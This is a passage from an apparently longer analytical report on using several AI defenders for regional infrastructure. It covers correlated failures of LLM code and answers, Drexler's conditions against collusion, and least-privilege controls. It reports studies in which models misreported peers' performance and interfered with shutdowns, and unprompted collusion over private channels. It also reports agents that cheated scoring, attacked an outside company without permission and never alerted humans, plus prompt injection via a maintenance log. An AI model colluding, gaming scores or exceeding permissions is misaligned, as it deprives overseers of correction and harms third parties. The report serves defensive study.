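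A smaller group of failures came from the specification, which is unclear about how to measure a certain angle. Programs from one Gemini model used a different method from the reference program, and the two disagreed on values very close to the threshold. It is debatable whether those programs were wrong. But a region that gives all its defenders the same ambiguous rules could see the same kind of failure, even if different developers build them.

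Voting still helped. When the researchers took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which caused more than half of all the individual failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each.

Voting removed the one-off mistakes but left the common one, so the remaining failures were nearly all of one kind. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed on 416 cases on average, close to the maximum of 419 for any group, presumably because two members usually shared the circle mistake and outvoted the third. None of the Codex programs that passed the entry test ever failed, so a buyer who happened to choose Codex would have done at least as well as any group.

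### Voting on a wider range of problems

A single specification with awkward geometry is a narrow basis for conclusions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. The study excluded problems that proved too easy or too hard for most programs, as well as programs that failed any of three basic tests.

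For every pair of programs, the researchers compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance, given how many each failed. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the figure rose to 72%. The programs' failures thus overlapped most under unusual conditions, which an attack on infrastructure is likely to create.

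One program on its own passed every test for a problem 88% of the time. A majority vote raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. Nogueira and colleagues also worked out what fraction of the gain promised by independence the voting delivered, with 1 meaning all of it and 0 meaning none. The result was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. The choice of model made the most difference:

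| What varied in groups of three | Same for all three | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Some pairs of models did much better than the average. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures, and groups of five programs from those two achieved 0.69 of the possible gain. But the most reliable combination, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97% of problems, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone. The loss in quality from adding a weaker model from a second maker can therefore outweigh the benefit of diversity.

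The team also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most shared the error of relying on totals, such as a grid's dimensions, when the task required looking at how the values were laid out. Counting shared test failures made these programs look more diverse than they were. An attacker who understood the common error could probably devise an input to defeat each of them, even if no single input defeated them all.

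Pairing AI-written programs with human-written ones may achieve more. Almeida and colleagues compared programs from 14 AI models with about 19,000 that people had submitted for the same three problems on a contest site before AI coding tools were common. They studied pairs that fail only if both programs fail, as with two defenders when either may act alone.

On one problem, the programs compared each failed about once in 10,000 cases. Two human-written programs failed together 168 times less often than one did alone. The factor was 3,344 for two AI-written programs and 6,342 for one of each, not far from the 10,000 expected if failures were independent. On a second problem, where each program failed once in 100,000 cases, the mixed pair was again the best, but its factor of 407 was far below the 100,000 expected under independence. On a third, most AI-written programs did badly across nearly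 the whole test suite, possibly because they did not follow the required output format.

Some mixed pairs did better than independence predicts, a result that Littlewood, Popov and Strigini had thought might be only a mathematical curiosity. Almeida and colleagues caution that the most extreme ratios are misleading. If a reliable human-written program is paired with a poor AI-written one, the pair's record is far better than the average of the two, but nearly all of the pair's reliability comes from the human-written program.

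These results suggest that a region might gain more from pairing an AI defender with a conventional protection system than with a second AI. This advantage may shrink as programmers rely more on AI.

### When AI models give the same wrong answer

A defender spends much of its time judging evidence, which is more like answering questions than running a fixed program. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' wrong answers are. They used two public sets of results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings, and compared the ratings with people's.

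For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took every case in which two models were both wrong and checked whether they had picked the same wrong option. In the larger group of models this happened 42% of the time, against 13% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In the smaller group it was 60%, against 33%. Unlike the tests on programs, this measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, rather than how often both are wrong. A high figure is a problem for any voting scheme, because models that make the same mistake can outvote one that doesn't.

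Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict agreement on wrong answers. Having the same maker raised agreement by about 7 percentage points in the larger group and 2 points in the smaller. Accuracy mattered more in the smaller group, where two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average ones. The pattern held for models from different companies with different designs. A region that buys the best defender from each of several makers may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

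Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programs, where the stronger models' failures were less alike. The two results may be compatible. Weak programmers make the same simple errors, which strong ones avoid, but the few exam questions that strong models still get wrong may be those with one especially tempting wrong answer.

Some of those questions may also have the wrong answer marked as correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question whose official answer is B, but all four tested models answered D. They may well have agreed because they knew the right answer. In a small sample, the same study also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, so a defender's stated confidence would be a poor warning of shared errors.

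Multiple-choice questions introduce other distortions. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) reordered the answer options for 24 models and found that, apart from general ability, the largest shared pattern was a preference for certain letters. That pattern depended on one small model, and only a slight excess remained without that model.

Correlated errors also appear in tests without lettered options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. Defenders would have the same problem, because an attack that looks like normal operation will mislead any defender that relies on past experience.

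Shared errors also make one AI less reliable as a check on another. Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same ones. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the grader.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Most of these studies compare models two at a time, but the risk to a region with several defenders also depends on how often all of them fail together. Figures for pairs don't determine that rate. For example, if three systems each fail half the time and the failures of any two are independent, all three might fail together a quarter of the time or never, depending on how the third system's failures relate to those of the other two.

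Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured joint failures among 67 models from 21 makers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted only 2.3%. The excess looks like a shared cause that makes every system fail at once, which is the term c in the earlier formula for n systems. The 5.2% figure rests on 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a few errors in the answer key would change the estimate noticeably.

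Chen's results also suggest roughly how large the shared cause might be. In a smaller comparison of fifteen models from nine makers, the best model got 7.7% of a mixed set of questions wrong, and all fifteen got 3.3% wrong. Every model therefore failed on about 43% of the questions that the best model got wrong. On a harder set, the share was 20%. In the earlier calculation for layouts B and C, dividing the job only about halved the risk of losing all protection when a common cause accounted for 46% of failures. Exam questions are a poor stand-in for attacks, but these shares are well above the 1% to 10% that engineers assume for well-designed redundant equipment.

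In the same comparison, using models from different makers reduced the correlation between errors only slightly. On the mixed set, the average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same maker and 0.46 for models from different makers. On the harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the best single model unless something in the question indicated which model to trust. Four automated methods for choosing a model captured almost none of the possible gain.

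### Choosing models that fail differently

If the maker's name is a weak guide, a buyer needs another way to find models that fail differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared failures from ordinary samples of models' writing. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 responses per model to each prompt. They then measured how much two models' responses differed by compressing them, much as a zip program shrinks a file.

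Compression works by exploiting repeated patterns. If two texts have many patterns in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one. Let C(x) be the compressed size of text x, and C(xy) the compressed size of x and y joined together. The distance between them is:

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

If x shrinks to 100 units, y to 120 and both together to 130, the distance is 30/120, or 0.25. If both together shrink only to 210 units, the distance is about 0.92.

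Part of this distance depends only on which characters each model uses most. Tieman and Markou therefore scrambled the order of the bytes in every response, measured the distances again, and removed the part that the scrambled text could explain. The remainder reflected how the models ordered their text. They compared this measure with a standard measure of similarity in meaning.

They next gave the models questions from ten unrelated benchmarks and recorded how often each of the 703 possible pairs gave the same wrong answer, after correcting for chance. Pairs whose writing differed more in this sense shared fewer errors. The correlation was −0.216 after allowing for the models' ability and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The rate of shared errors beyond chance was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, a fall of 48%. Similarity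 of meaning barely predicted shared errors, with a rate of 0.141 for the pairs most similar in meaning and 0.139 for the most different.

The relationship is real but weak, and on six of the ten benchmarks the effect by itself was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou did not test whether picking dissimilar models makes a group more reliable. Still, the method needs no access to a model's inner workings, so a region could use it to narrow a list of defenders before testing them on realistic attacks.

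### Why systems from different makers resemble one another

The usual explanation for shared faults is common training data. Developers train large models on much of the same public internet, so the models pick up the same misconceptions and gaps. Almeida and colleagues suspect that AI-written programs share faults because the models learned from the same public code. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* adds two possible causes, similar training on human feedback and the similar design of nearly all current models. None of these studies changed the training data and measured the effect, so the training-data explanation is plausible but untested.

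Models can also come to share faults through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model learns some of the stronger model's mistakes along with its correct answers. Two companies that never exchange code or data can therefore build models with similar blind spots if both distill from the same third model. None of the experiments separates the effect of distillation from that of shared training data.

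The evidence is clearer when models have a common base. Many companies adapt an existing model because training a large one from scratch is expensive. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.9%, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. A region that wants different defenders would need each maker to disclose which model its product is built on and which models produced its training data.

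Defenders can also fail together because they receive the same information. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes several AI reviewers that check a proposed change to a computer system. Each receives the same request and evidence, follows the voting rules and answers on time, yet together they approve a change that breaks an important security boundary. The paper lists shared prompts, tools and evidence as possible causes, besides common models and training data. In layout C, the two defenders of the water works might come from different makers and still both trust the same falsified pressure gauge.

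Shared cloud services and chips cause a different kind of joint failure. Two defenders with quite different judgement will both stop working if they run in one data centre and it loses power, or if the same faulty driver crashes the processors they both use. The experiments on programs and exam questions don't measure this, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus explicitly left network outages and tool crashes out of their study. Shared infrastructure is probably the easiest common cause to deal with, because a region can insist on separate premises and suppliers, whereas nobody can easily find an alternative to the internet for training data.

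### Random tests and deliberate attackers

None of these experiments includes an attacker who looks for faults that several systems share. In the repeat of the anti-missile experiment, only 429 inputs, or 0.04% of the total, defeated two or more programs, so a random input would rarely do so. But nearly a third of the voting groups failed on at least one input, and an attacker who knew those inputs could defeat the same groups every time.

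The groups that never failed may still be unsafe. A million random cases can miss a fault that affects one input in a billion, but an attacker may find it by reading the specification and thinking about where programmers go wrong. If defenders run on commercial models, attackers can also buy access to the same models and practise on them. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

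However, the experiments may overstate how often defenders with partitioned access would fail together, because every program and model in a test received the same input. Two defenders in layout C share only one service, and each also reads data from a second service that the other can't see. A trick that fools one defender about the water works may look suspicious to the other, which can compare the water works data with telecoms traffic. None of these studies tested whether that extra information makes the defenders' failures more independent.

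The tests also provide little information about which kind of error is common. The anti-missile experiments counted launching at a harmless object, ignoring a real missile, and getting any of the 240 intermediate results wrong as failures, without distinguishing between them. A region choosing between letting either defender act and requiring both to agree would need separate figures for how often both fail to act when they should and how often both act when they shouldn't.

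## Whether AI defenders would share harmful aims or collude

The wrong answers in those experiments were presumably honest mistakes. A defender could also do harm because training gave it an aim its makers never intended. Several defenders could become harmful together in this way, even if all of them are very good at recognising threats.

Defenders can develop the same harmful aim without any contact between them. Suppose four makers each reward their defender for keeping the number of reported incidents low. Each defender may learn to leave incidents out of its reports, and all four would then hide attacks from the region's operators. Defenders collude when they cooperate against the people they serve, which requires them to communicate or at least predict what the others will do. Cutting the links between defenders can make collusion harder, but it doesn't remove a harmful aim that each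 defender already has.

### Alignment techniques that fail under the same conditions

AI makers use alignment techniques to get a system to pursue the aims they intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai checked seven of these techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail.

Three of the techniques are fairly cheap and fit the way companies already train models. A model can learn from people's ratings of its answers, from ratings by another AI that follows written principles, or from a weaker supervisor ("weak-to-strong" training). The other four are less established. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal activity corresponding to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then uses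 the results to train a stronger AI. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |
| Models learn early on to fake good aims | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
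| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| AI systems collude | AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Makers won't accept the extra cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

The table omits three combinations that Dung and Mai marked as unclear. In their summary, they list iterated amplification as safe from faked aims and collusion, but in their discussion they say it may be prone to both.

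The three cheap techniques share five of the seven failure conditions, so a region could buy defenders from four makers and still have the alignment of all four fail in the same circumstances. Debate and representation engineering share only one, the failure of good behaviour to carry over. Dung and Mai therefore wanted more research on combining these two techniques in a single system. A region might get a similar benefit from two defenders, one relying on each technique. But Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model trained through debate.

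The condition about narrow training is especially relevant to security systems, because a defender's maker will probably train it on a lot of flawed code. Researchers found that models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated areas. Learning to spot flaws is different from learning to write them, but makers would be wise to test for the effect.

Dung and Mai called their analysis exploratory. They reasoned about each combination rather than measuring it, so the table doesn't show how likely any of these failures is. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, which might catch what training misses. Defenders that fail for the same reason may still develop different aims. When good behaviour fails to carry over to a new situation, one defender might start hiding incidents while another starts cutting off users at the slightest suspicion. Both would be harmful, but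 the second defender might well expose the first.

### Drexler's conditions for collusion

In a chapter of the 2019 report, Drexler answered the common objection that advanced AIs, if untrustworthy, will collude to defeat the checks they are meant to place on one another. He republished the chapter with new comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He assumes that any of these AIs might deceive people if it benefited from doing so, and examines what would make collusion a losing strategy.

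Drexler listed six conditions that help collusion and six opposite ones that disrupt it. The last column below applies them to layout C, the ring of four defenders.

| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Layout C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many | Four, with two per service |
| If one defects | The plan still works | The plan fails | Depends on the agreement rule |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Different makers, perhaps similar training |
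| Communication | Free | A few limited channels | Needed for passing on warnings |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | One-off and hard to observe | Repeated every day |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared | Largely shared |

Drexler then argued that designers can create the conditions that disrupt collusion, and that ordinary good engineering, with its rival proposals and outside critics, already tends to create them. So collusion isn't inevitable, and people could use AIs they don't trust to help make AI safe. But Drexler was writing about systems that answer questions. Defenders act on equipment and have to work together, which makes several of the conditions harder to arrange.

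A plan can be harder to keep secret when more colluders are involved. Suppose each of n colluders independently has a chance r of exposing the plan. The plan then stays secret with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at 10%, two colluders keep the secret 81% of the time, four 66% and twenty 12%. Layout C has few defenders, so it gets little of this benefit. The benefit also depends on the colluders deciding independently, so twenty copies of a model that never reports anything are no safer than two.

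Under either agreement rule, a single defector can cause one kind of harm without colluding. As with honest errors, one defender is enough to cause a blackout if either may act alone, or to let an attack through if both must agree. Requiring agreement does protect well against the worst wrong action, because damaging all four services would then take all four defenders instead of two.

Repetition matters because colluders can punish betrayal. Suppose that collusion is worth 3 units per round to each of two defenders, in whatever they value. A defender that betrays the other gets 5 units once and then 1 unit in every later round, because its partner no longer cooperates. If δ is the chance that there will be another round, the expected totals are:

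Collude: 3 / (1 − δ)

Betray: 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

With only one round, δ is 0, and betrayal yields 5 while collusion yields 3. Collusion becomes the better choice once δ is above one half, and δ is close to 1 for two defenders that work together for years. Drexler proposed preventing collusion by using fixed models that treat each problem separately and keep no memory of earlier ones. That suits a system that answers questions, but a defender with no memory would struggle to notice an intruder who moves gradually through a network over weeks.

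Limits on communication raise a similar problem, because the telecoms defender has to be able to warn the power defender when an attack is heading its way. A region could allow only short messages in a fixed format and keep a record of them all, though this would reduce performance somewhat. It would also have to watch for unofficial channels, since any system that two defenders can both change might carry messages. Withholding knowledge is harder still, because each defender needs to know roughly what its partner does, and models trained on much of the same public text share a lot of other knowledge.

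### Could more capable systems cooperate anyway?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, rejected Drexler's argument. He replied that if twenty systems far more intelligent than people can all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, it is hubris for people to assume they can stop them. Such systems might cooperate without communicating, because each could work out how the others are likely to reason and cooperate with those that would probably reciprocate. People couldn't predict the systems nearly as well, so they couldn't take part in this cooperation.

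This reply also challenges the idea that different objectives prevent collusion. Two defenders might each want control of the region for unrelated purposes. If the operators stay in charge, neither gets it. If the defenders remove the operators and then flip a coin for control, each has a 50% chance. Both would therefore prefer to collude. Only exactly opposed aims would remove this common interest, because each defender would then lose as much from the other's victory as it gained from its own. Yudkowsky doubted that present training methods could set a system's aims so precisely.

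Drexler answered that the original claim was only that some designs prevent collusion. Describing another design in which AIs would collude doesn't refute that, and Drexler thought that dismissing the whole approach would require something close to a proof. This is a fair reply to the claim that collusion is inevitable, but a region has to choose a particular design and needs to know how likely it is to work. Others in the debate pointed out that AIs with different aims also have reasons to turn on one another, and that any whose aims partly match people's might side with people.

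On an intermediate view, careful design can make collusion very unlikely in a large group, but two very capable systems left to deal freely with each other will almost certainly collude. That would make the pairs in layout C its weak point. The region could add more defenders to each service, but each one would add permissions that an attacker could steal. It might be safer to add AIs that can only read the defenders' records and report to people. Colluders would then have to win over or deceive more systems, and none of the added systems could open a breaker.

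### Unprompted cooperation between AIs

Drexler and Yudkowsky argue mainly about systems more capable than people. Experiments in 2026 tested whether existing models cooperate against instructions without being asked.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter and colleagues, bears directly on defenders that check each other. The researchers gave eight leading models tasks whose honest completion would lead to the shutdown of another AI. They told the models about their past dealings with the other AI but never told them to protect it. All eight sometimes protected it anyway, for instance by misreporting its performance or interfering with its shutdown. They did so more often for AIs that had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%.

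A replication with five of the models, *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The replicators also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models in this comparison, the protection was about as strong for the human as for the AI. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AIs, but the protection is still a concern for a region that relies on one defender to report another's faults. Two defenders that have worked together well for years would have the kind of record that made models most protective.

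*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of AI agents that had to schedule meetings, assign software work or transfer hospital patients. The researchers gave two agents in a team a private channel, with no instruction to misuse it, and compared these teams with ones that had only a public channel. In 11 of the 19 models tested, the pair gained some advantage over its teammates. This is weak evidence by itself, because if the channel had no effect and chance favoured neither side, 11 or more models would show an advantage about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to put its own joint reward first, 15 models showed an advantage, and a result at least that strong would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

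The unprompted pairs also did little damage to the team's overall results. An AI judge found their conversations clearly more collusive in only two models, so an operator who read only the messages would have missed most of the cases where a pair gained. In other cases, agents planned to collude and then acted normally. A region would therefore need to compare what defenders say with what they do.

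When the researchers told agents to do harm, the damage depended heavily on the agents' positions. In the hospital task, ordinary teams had a loss between 0.04 and 0.09, where 0 is the best possible result. Pairs told to damage the team at a loss to themselves raised this to between 0.16 and 0.30 if one of them controlled the shared supplies. Pairs of ordinary departments had fewer ways to do damage and raised it to 0.20 at most. A region's power grid defender would be in a similar position to the agent that controlled the supplies, since all the other services need electricity.

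Nakamura and colleagues significantly reduced collusion by auditing the private channel and, in another test, by checking agents' claims against independent records. But most of their teams were copies of one model, so the results may overstate how readily defenders from different makers would collude. The design also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an additional channel.

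A much larger case occurred outside any study of collusion. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, meant to work in isolation, on a test of hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them began to exchange messages without permission. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and they worked together on ways to cheat the scoring. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the test was scored. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the group.

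The investigators found that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did. If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so was about six in a million. Either the true chance was far lower or the agents' choices were closely linked. About 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of a single internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The case is strong evidence that having many agents doesn't by itself prevent collusion, but it is little evidence about defenders from different makers. One researcher noted that earlier training to collaborate in certain situations might explain some of the behaviour.

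Agents occasionally restrained one another, though ethical objections rarely changed what they did. In one case, an agent asked the group whether it should email a real person to request access to data, and dropped the idea after another agent objected on ethical grounds.

The investigation also illustrates a problem with using AI to monitor AI. There was too much material for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making errors and didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident they would have detected lies. A region that uses an AI to monitor its defenders could avoid part of this problem by buying the monitor from a company that supplies none of the defenders.

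### Deliberately different goals

If similar AIs cooperate too readily, one possible response is to give them different goals. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* and called it "agentic neurodivergence". Several AIs with unrelated or only partly overlapping goals would compete and cooperate, and if one became harmful, the others would counterbalance it.

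Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues start from the claim that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible. They rely on results by Gödel and Turing, which show that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system and that no general method can predict what every program will do. From these results, they infer that any AI with general intelligence will sometimes behave in ways nobody can foresee or fully control. The inference is open to question, because a limit on methods that must work for every program doesn't rule out proving that one particular program is safe. But the proposal doesn't really depend on it, since a region has reason to plan for imperfect alignment even if perfect alignment is possible.

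The argument that more AIs are safer is weaker. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues state that the probability of all the AIs becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows, provided that their goals are unrelated. This is true if the AIs fail independently, since the probability that all n fail is then pⁿ, where p is the probability that each one fails. But unrelated goals don't guarantee independence. AIs with different goals can share training faults, meet the same misleading evidence or, as Yudkowsky argues, have a common interest in removing human control.

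King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave AIs different priorities, such as human welfare or the environment, then asked them ethically provocative questions in conversation and tried to push them towards extreme positions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions, but would also be harder to correct if they were already off course. Open-source models changed position more easily and expressed a wider range of views, which the researchers considered more resilient.

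A wide range of opinions in a debate does not show that AI defenders would control a power grid safely. A defender that is open to correction by other defenders would also be easier to influence for an attacker who can send it messages. Operators can withdraw a faulty defender's permissions, so they don't need to persuade it.

Different goals would also cause trouble when nothing has gone wrong with the AIs. Suppose one defender puts the environment first and another puts uninterrupted supply first. During an attack on a power station, the first might shut the station down to prevent a chemical leak while the second tries to keep it running for the hospitals. Elected officials or the operators should decide before the attack which priority matters more. If the defenders decide by their own values, the outcome depends on which one has the necessary permission or acts first.

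Drexler's opposed objectives can be much narrower than this. A region could give all its defenders the same priorities and still reward one system for finding flaws in another's plans. This critic would need access to the plans and the evidence behind them, but not permission to operate the equipment.

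## What restricted permissions contain

An AI critic without permission to operate equipment can do only limited harm, whatever its aims, if something outside the critic enforces the restriction. The same is true of a defender permitted to operate only one of four services. Partitioned access should still work even if the makers' alignment techniques fail, so it can't rely on the defender's cooperation.

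### Least privilege and its enforcement

The rule of least privilege dates from when many people shared one computer. In 1975, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles for such machines. One was that programs and users should have only the privileges they need, which limits the damage from an accident or an attack. In one example, an airline lets boarding staff, but not reservation staff, print passenger lists, so that a police request for a list goes to the right level of management.

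Two of the other principles also apply to defenders. The first is that access should be refused unless it is explicitly permitted, so a region should list the commands a defender may send instead of the forbidden ones. The second is that the protection mechanism should be small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line.

Organisations often grant far more access than a job needs. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) cite one vendor's finding that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also describe a coding agent that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one software project. A common type of access token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can reach.

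A faulty or hijacked defender may ignore an instruction such as "stay out of the water works". One way to enforce the limit from outside the defender is to require a credential, a digital token, with each command. For example, when the power defender sends a command to open a breaker, a gateway in front of the grid's controls passes it on only after checking that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers that breaker. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* for making this check at every action, since knowing which agent sent a request doesn't establish that the agent is allowed to take the requested action.

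In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, a separate program issues the agents' credentials. Each agent has a few permanent permissions, and the issuer temporarily lends it more. The design treats the agent and everything it reads as possibly hostile. It trusts only the issuer, the checks at the equipment, the stored rules and the log.

Network separation removes the route an attacker would use. If no connection leads from the power defender's computers to the valves at the water works, a stolen water credential is useless there. A one-way link separates networks partially, using an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The telecoms defender could read the grid's alarms through such a link but could not send commands back. Defenders could then monitor systems they can't control, which would recover some of the coverage that partitioning loses. The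 link doesn't protect the receiving defender, though, because the incoming data may contain text that an attacker wrote to mislead it.

The credential issuer is an obvious target. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that whether someone can reach a file also depends on whether they can change its permissions, and on whether they can change who may change them. By that test, the issuer is a single point of failure. But an issuer can be a short, fixed program that people can check in full, which nobody can do with a large AI model.

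### What a hijacked power defender could reach

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a maintenance log, and the AI that protects the grid reads the log and obeys. This is called prompt injection.

In layout A the AI is the guardian, and the attacker can now open breakers, close valves, cut phone links and shut down hospital systems. In layout B the AI is defender 1, whose credentials work only on the grid. The attacker can still cause a blackout, which would soon disrupt the other three services, because partitioned access blocks commands to those services but not the physical effects of losing power. The other three defenders still work and can prepare their own services for the blackout, but none of them has permission to close the breakers again.

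In layout C, defender 1 covers both power and water, and the outcome depends on the agreement rule.

| Layout | What the attacker can command | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| A | All four services | Engineers |
| B | Power | Engineers |
| C, either defender may act | Power and water | Defender 4 for power, defender 2 for water, or engineers |
| C, both must agree | Nothing alone, but can block every response for power and water | Engineers, by removing defender 1 |

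When either defender may act alone, defender 4 can close the breakers that defender 1 has opened, but defender 1 can open them again. Repeated switching could damage the equipment, so the region would need a quick way to withdraw one defender's credentials. But Saltzer and Schroeder noted that withdrawing access while someone is using it can badly disrupt the work, and a defender may be halfway through a legitimate sequence of switching.

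A faulty defender can reach the same equipment as a hijacked one. It is less likely to pick the most damaging command, but it may repeat a bad one very quickly. A cap on how many breakers a defender can open in an hour would limit the damage in both cases.

### A test of task-based permissions

Narrow permissions sometimes block legitimate work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how often this happened for office agents and how much access the limits removed.

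The evaluation used 600 tasks at a fictional company with six departments. A language model generated the tasks and listed which of 15 permissions each one needed, such as reading a database or emailing people outside the company. Noyan gave the riskiest permissions a weight of 3 and the others 2 or 1, so an agent that holds all 15 has a total exposure of 31.

The system grants a permission only if it passes three filters. The first is a fixed limit for each department. The second is a small language model that reads the task and predicts which permissions it needs. Noyan trained this model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The third is a short list of forbidden pairs, such as reading a database and sending web requests, with exceptions for departments whose work requires both.

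| Limits in force | Exposure removed | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Department limits | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task predictions | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus forbidden pairs | 84.4% | 23% |

Department limits obstruct almost no tasks but leave most of the exposure in place. Task predictions remove most of it but obstruct 23% of tasks. Because the test had only 100 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should obstruct fewer than 10% of tasks and that at least 90% of its grants should be correct, averaged across the permissions. No setting met both conditions. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, made the predictions, the share of obstructed tasks fell to 11%, but the excess permissions nearly doubled.

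With both limits in force, an average of 4.85 out of 31 points of exposure remain, and only about half a point is excess. The rest comes from permissions that the tasks need, so a hijacker would still have them. For the power defender, these would include permission to open breakers.

The forbidden pairs added nothing while the predictions worked. Noyan also considered the case where an attacker got past the predictor, leaving only the department limits and the forbidden pairs. In three departments, the pairs then removed between 11.5% and 13.6% of the remaining exposure, but blocked 6%, 22% and 31% of legitimate tasks. They had no effect in the other three. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both halves of the pair that blocked them. The department's limits included both, so the rule removed one before work began. Checking for the pair during the work should avoid nearly all of these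 mistakes, but Noyan has not tested this.

Every task in the evaluation was legitimate, so the results indicate how much less access a hijacker would have, but not how hard the filters are to fool. An attacker who can alter the task description can make the predictor grant too much access.

The method also suits some defensive jobs better than others. An instruction like "Install this update on the controllers at substation 12" makes clear what access is needed, much as an office task does. For open-ended work like "Protect the grid tonight", nobody knows in advance which breakers an attack will involve, so the defender needs either standing permissions or a quick way to get more. Asking a person each time may not be much of a safeguard. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of a coding agent's requests, which could mean that the requests were reasonable or that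 people had stopped reading them.

### What splitting an agent costs

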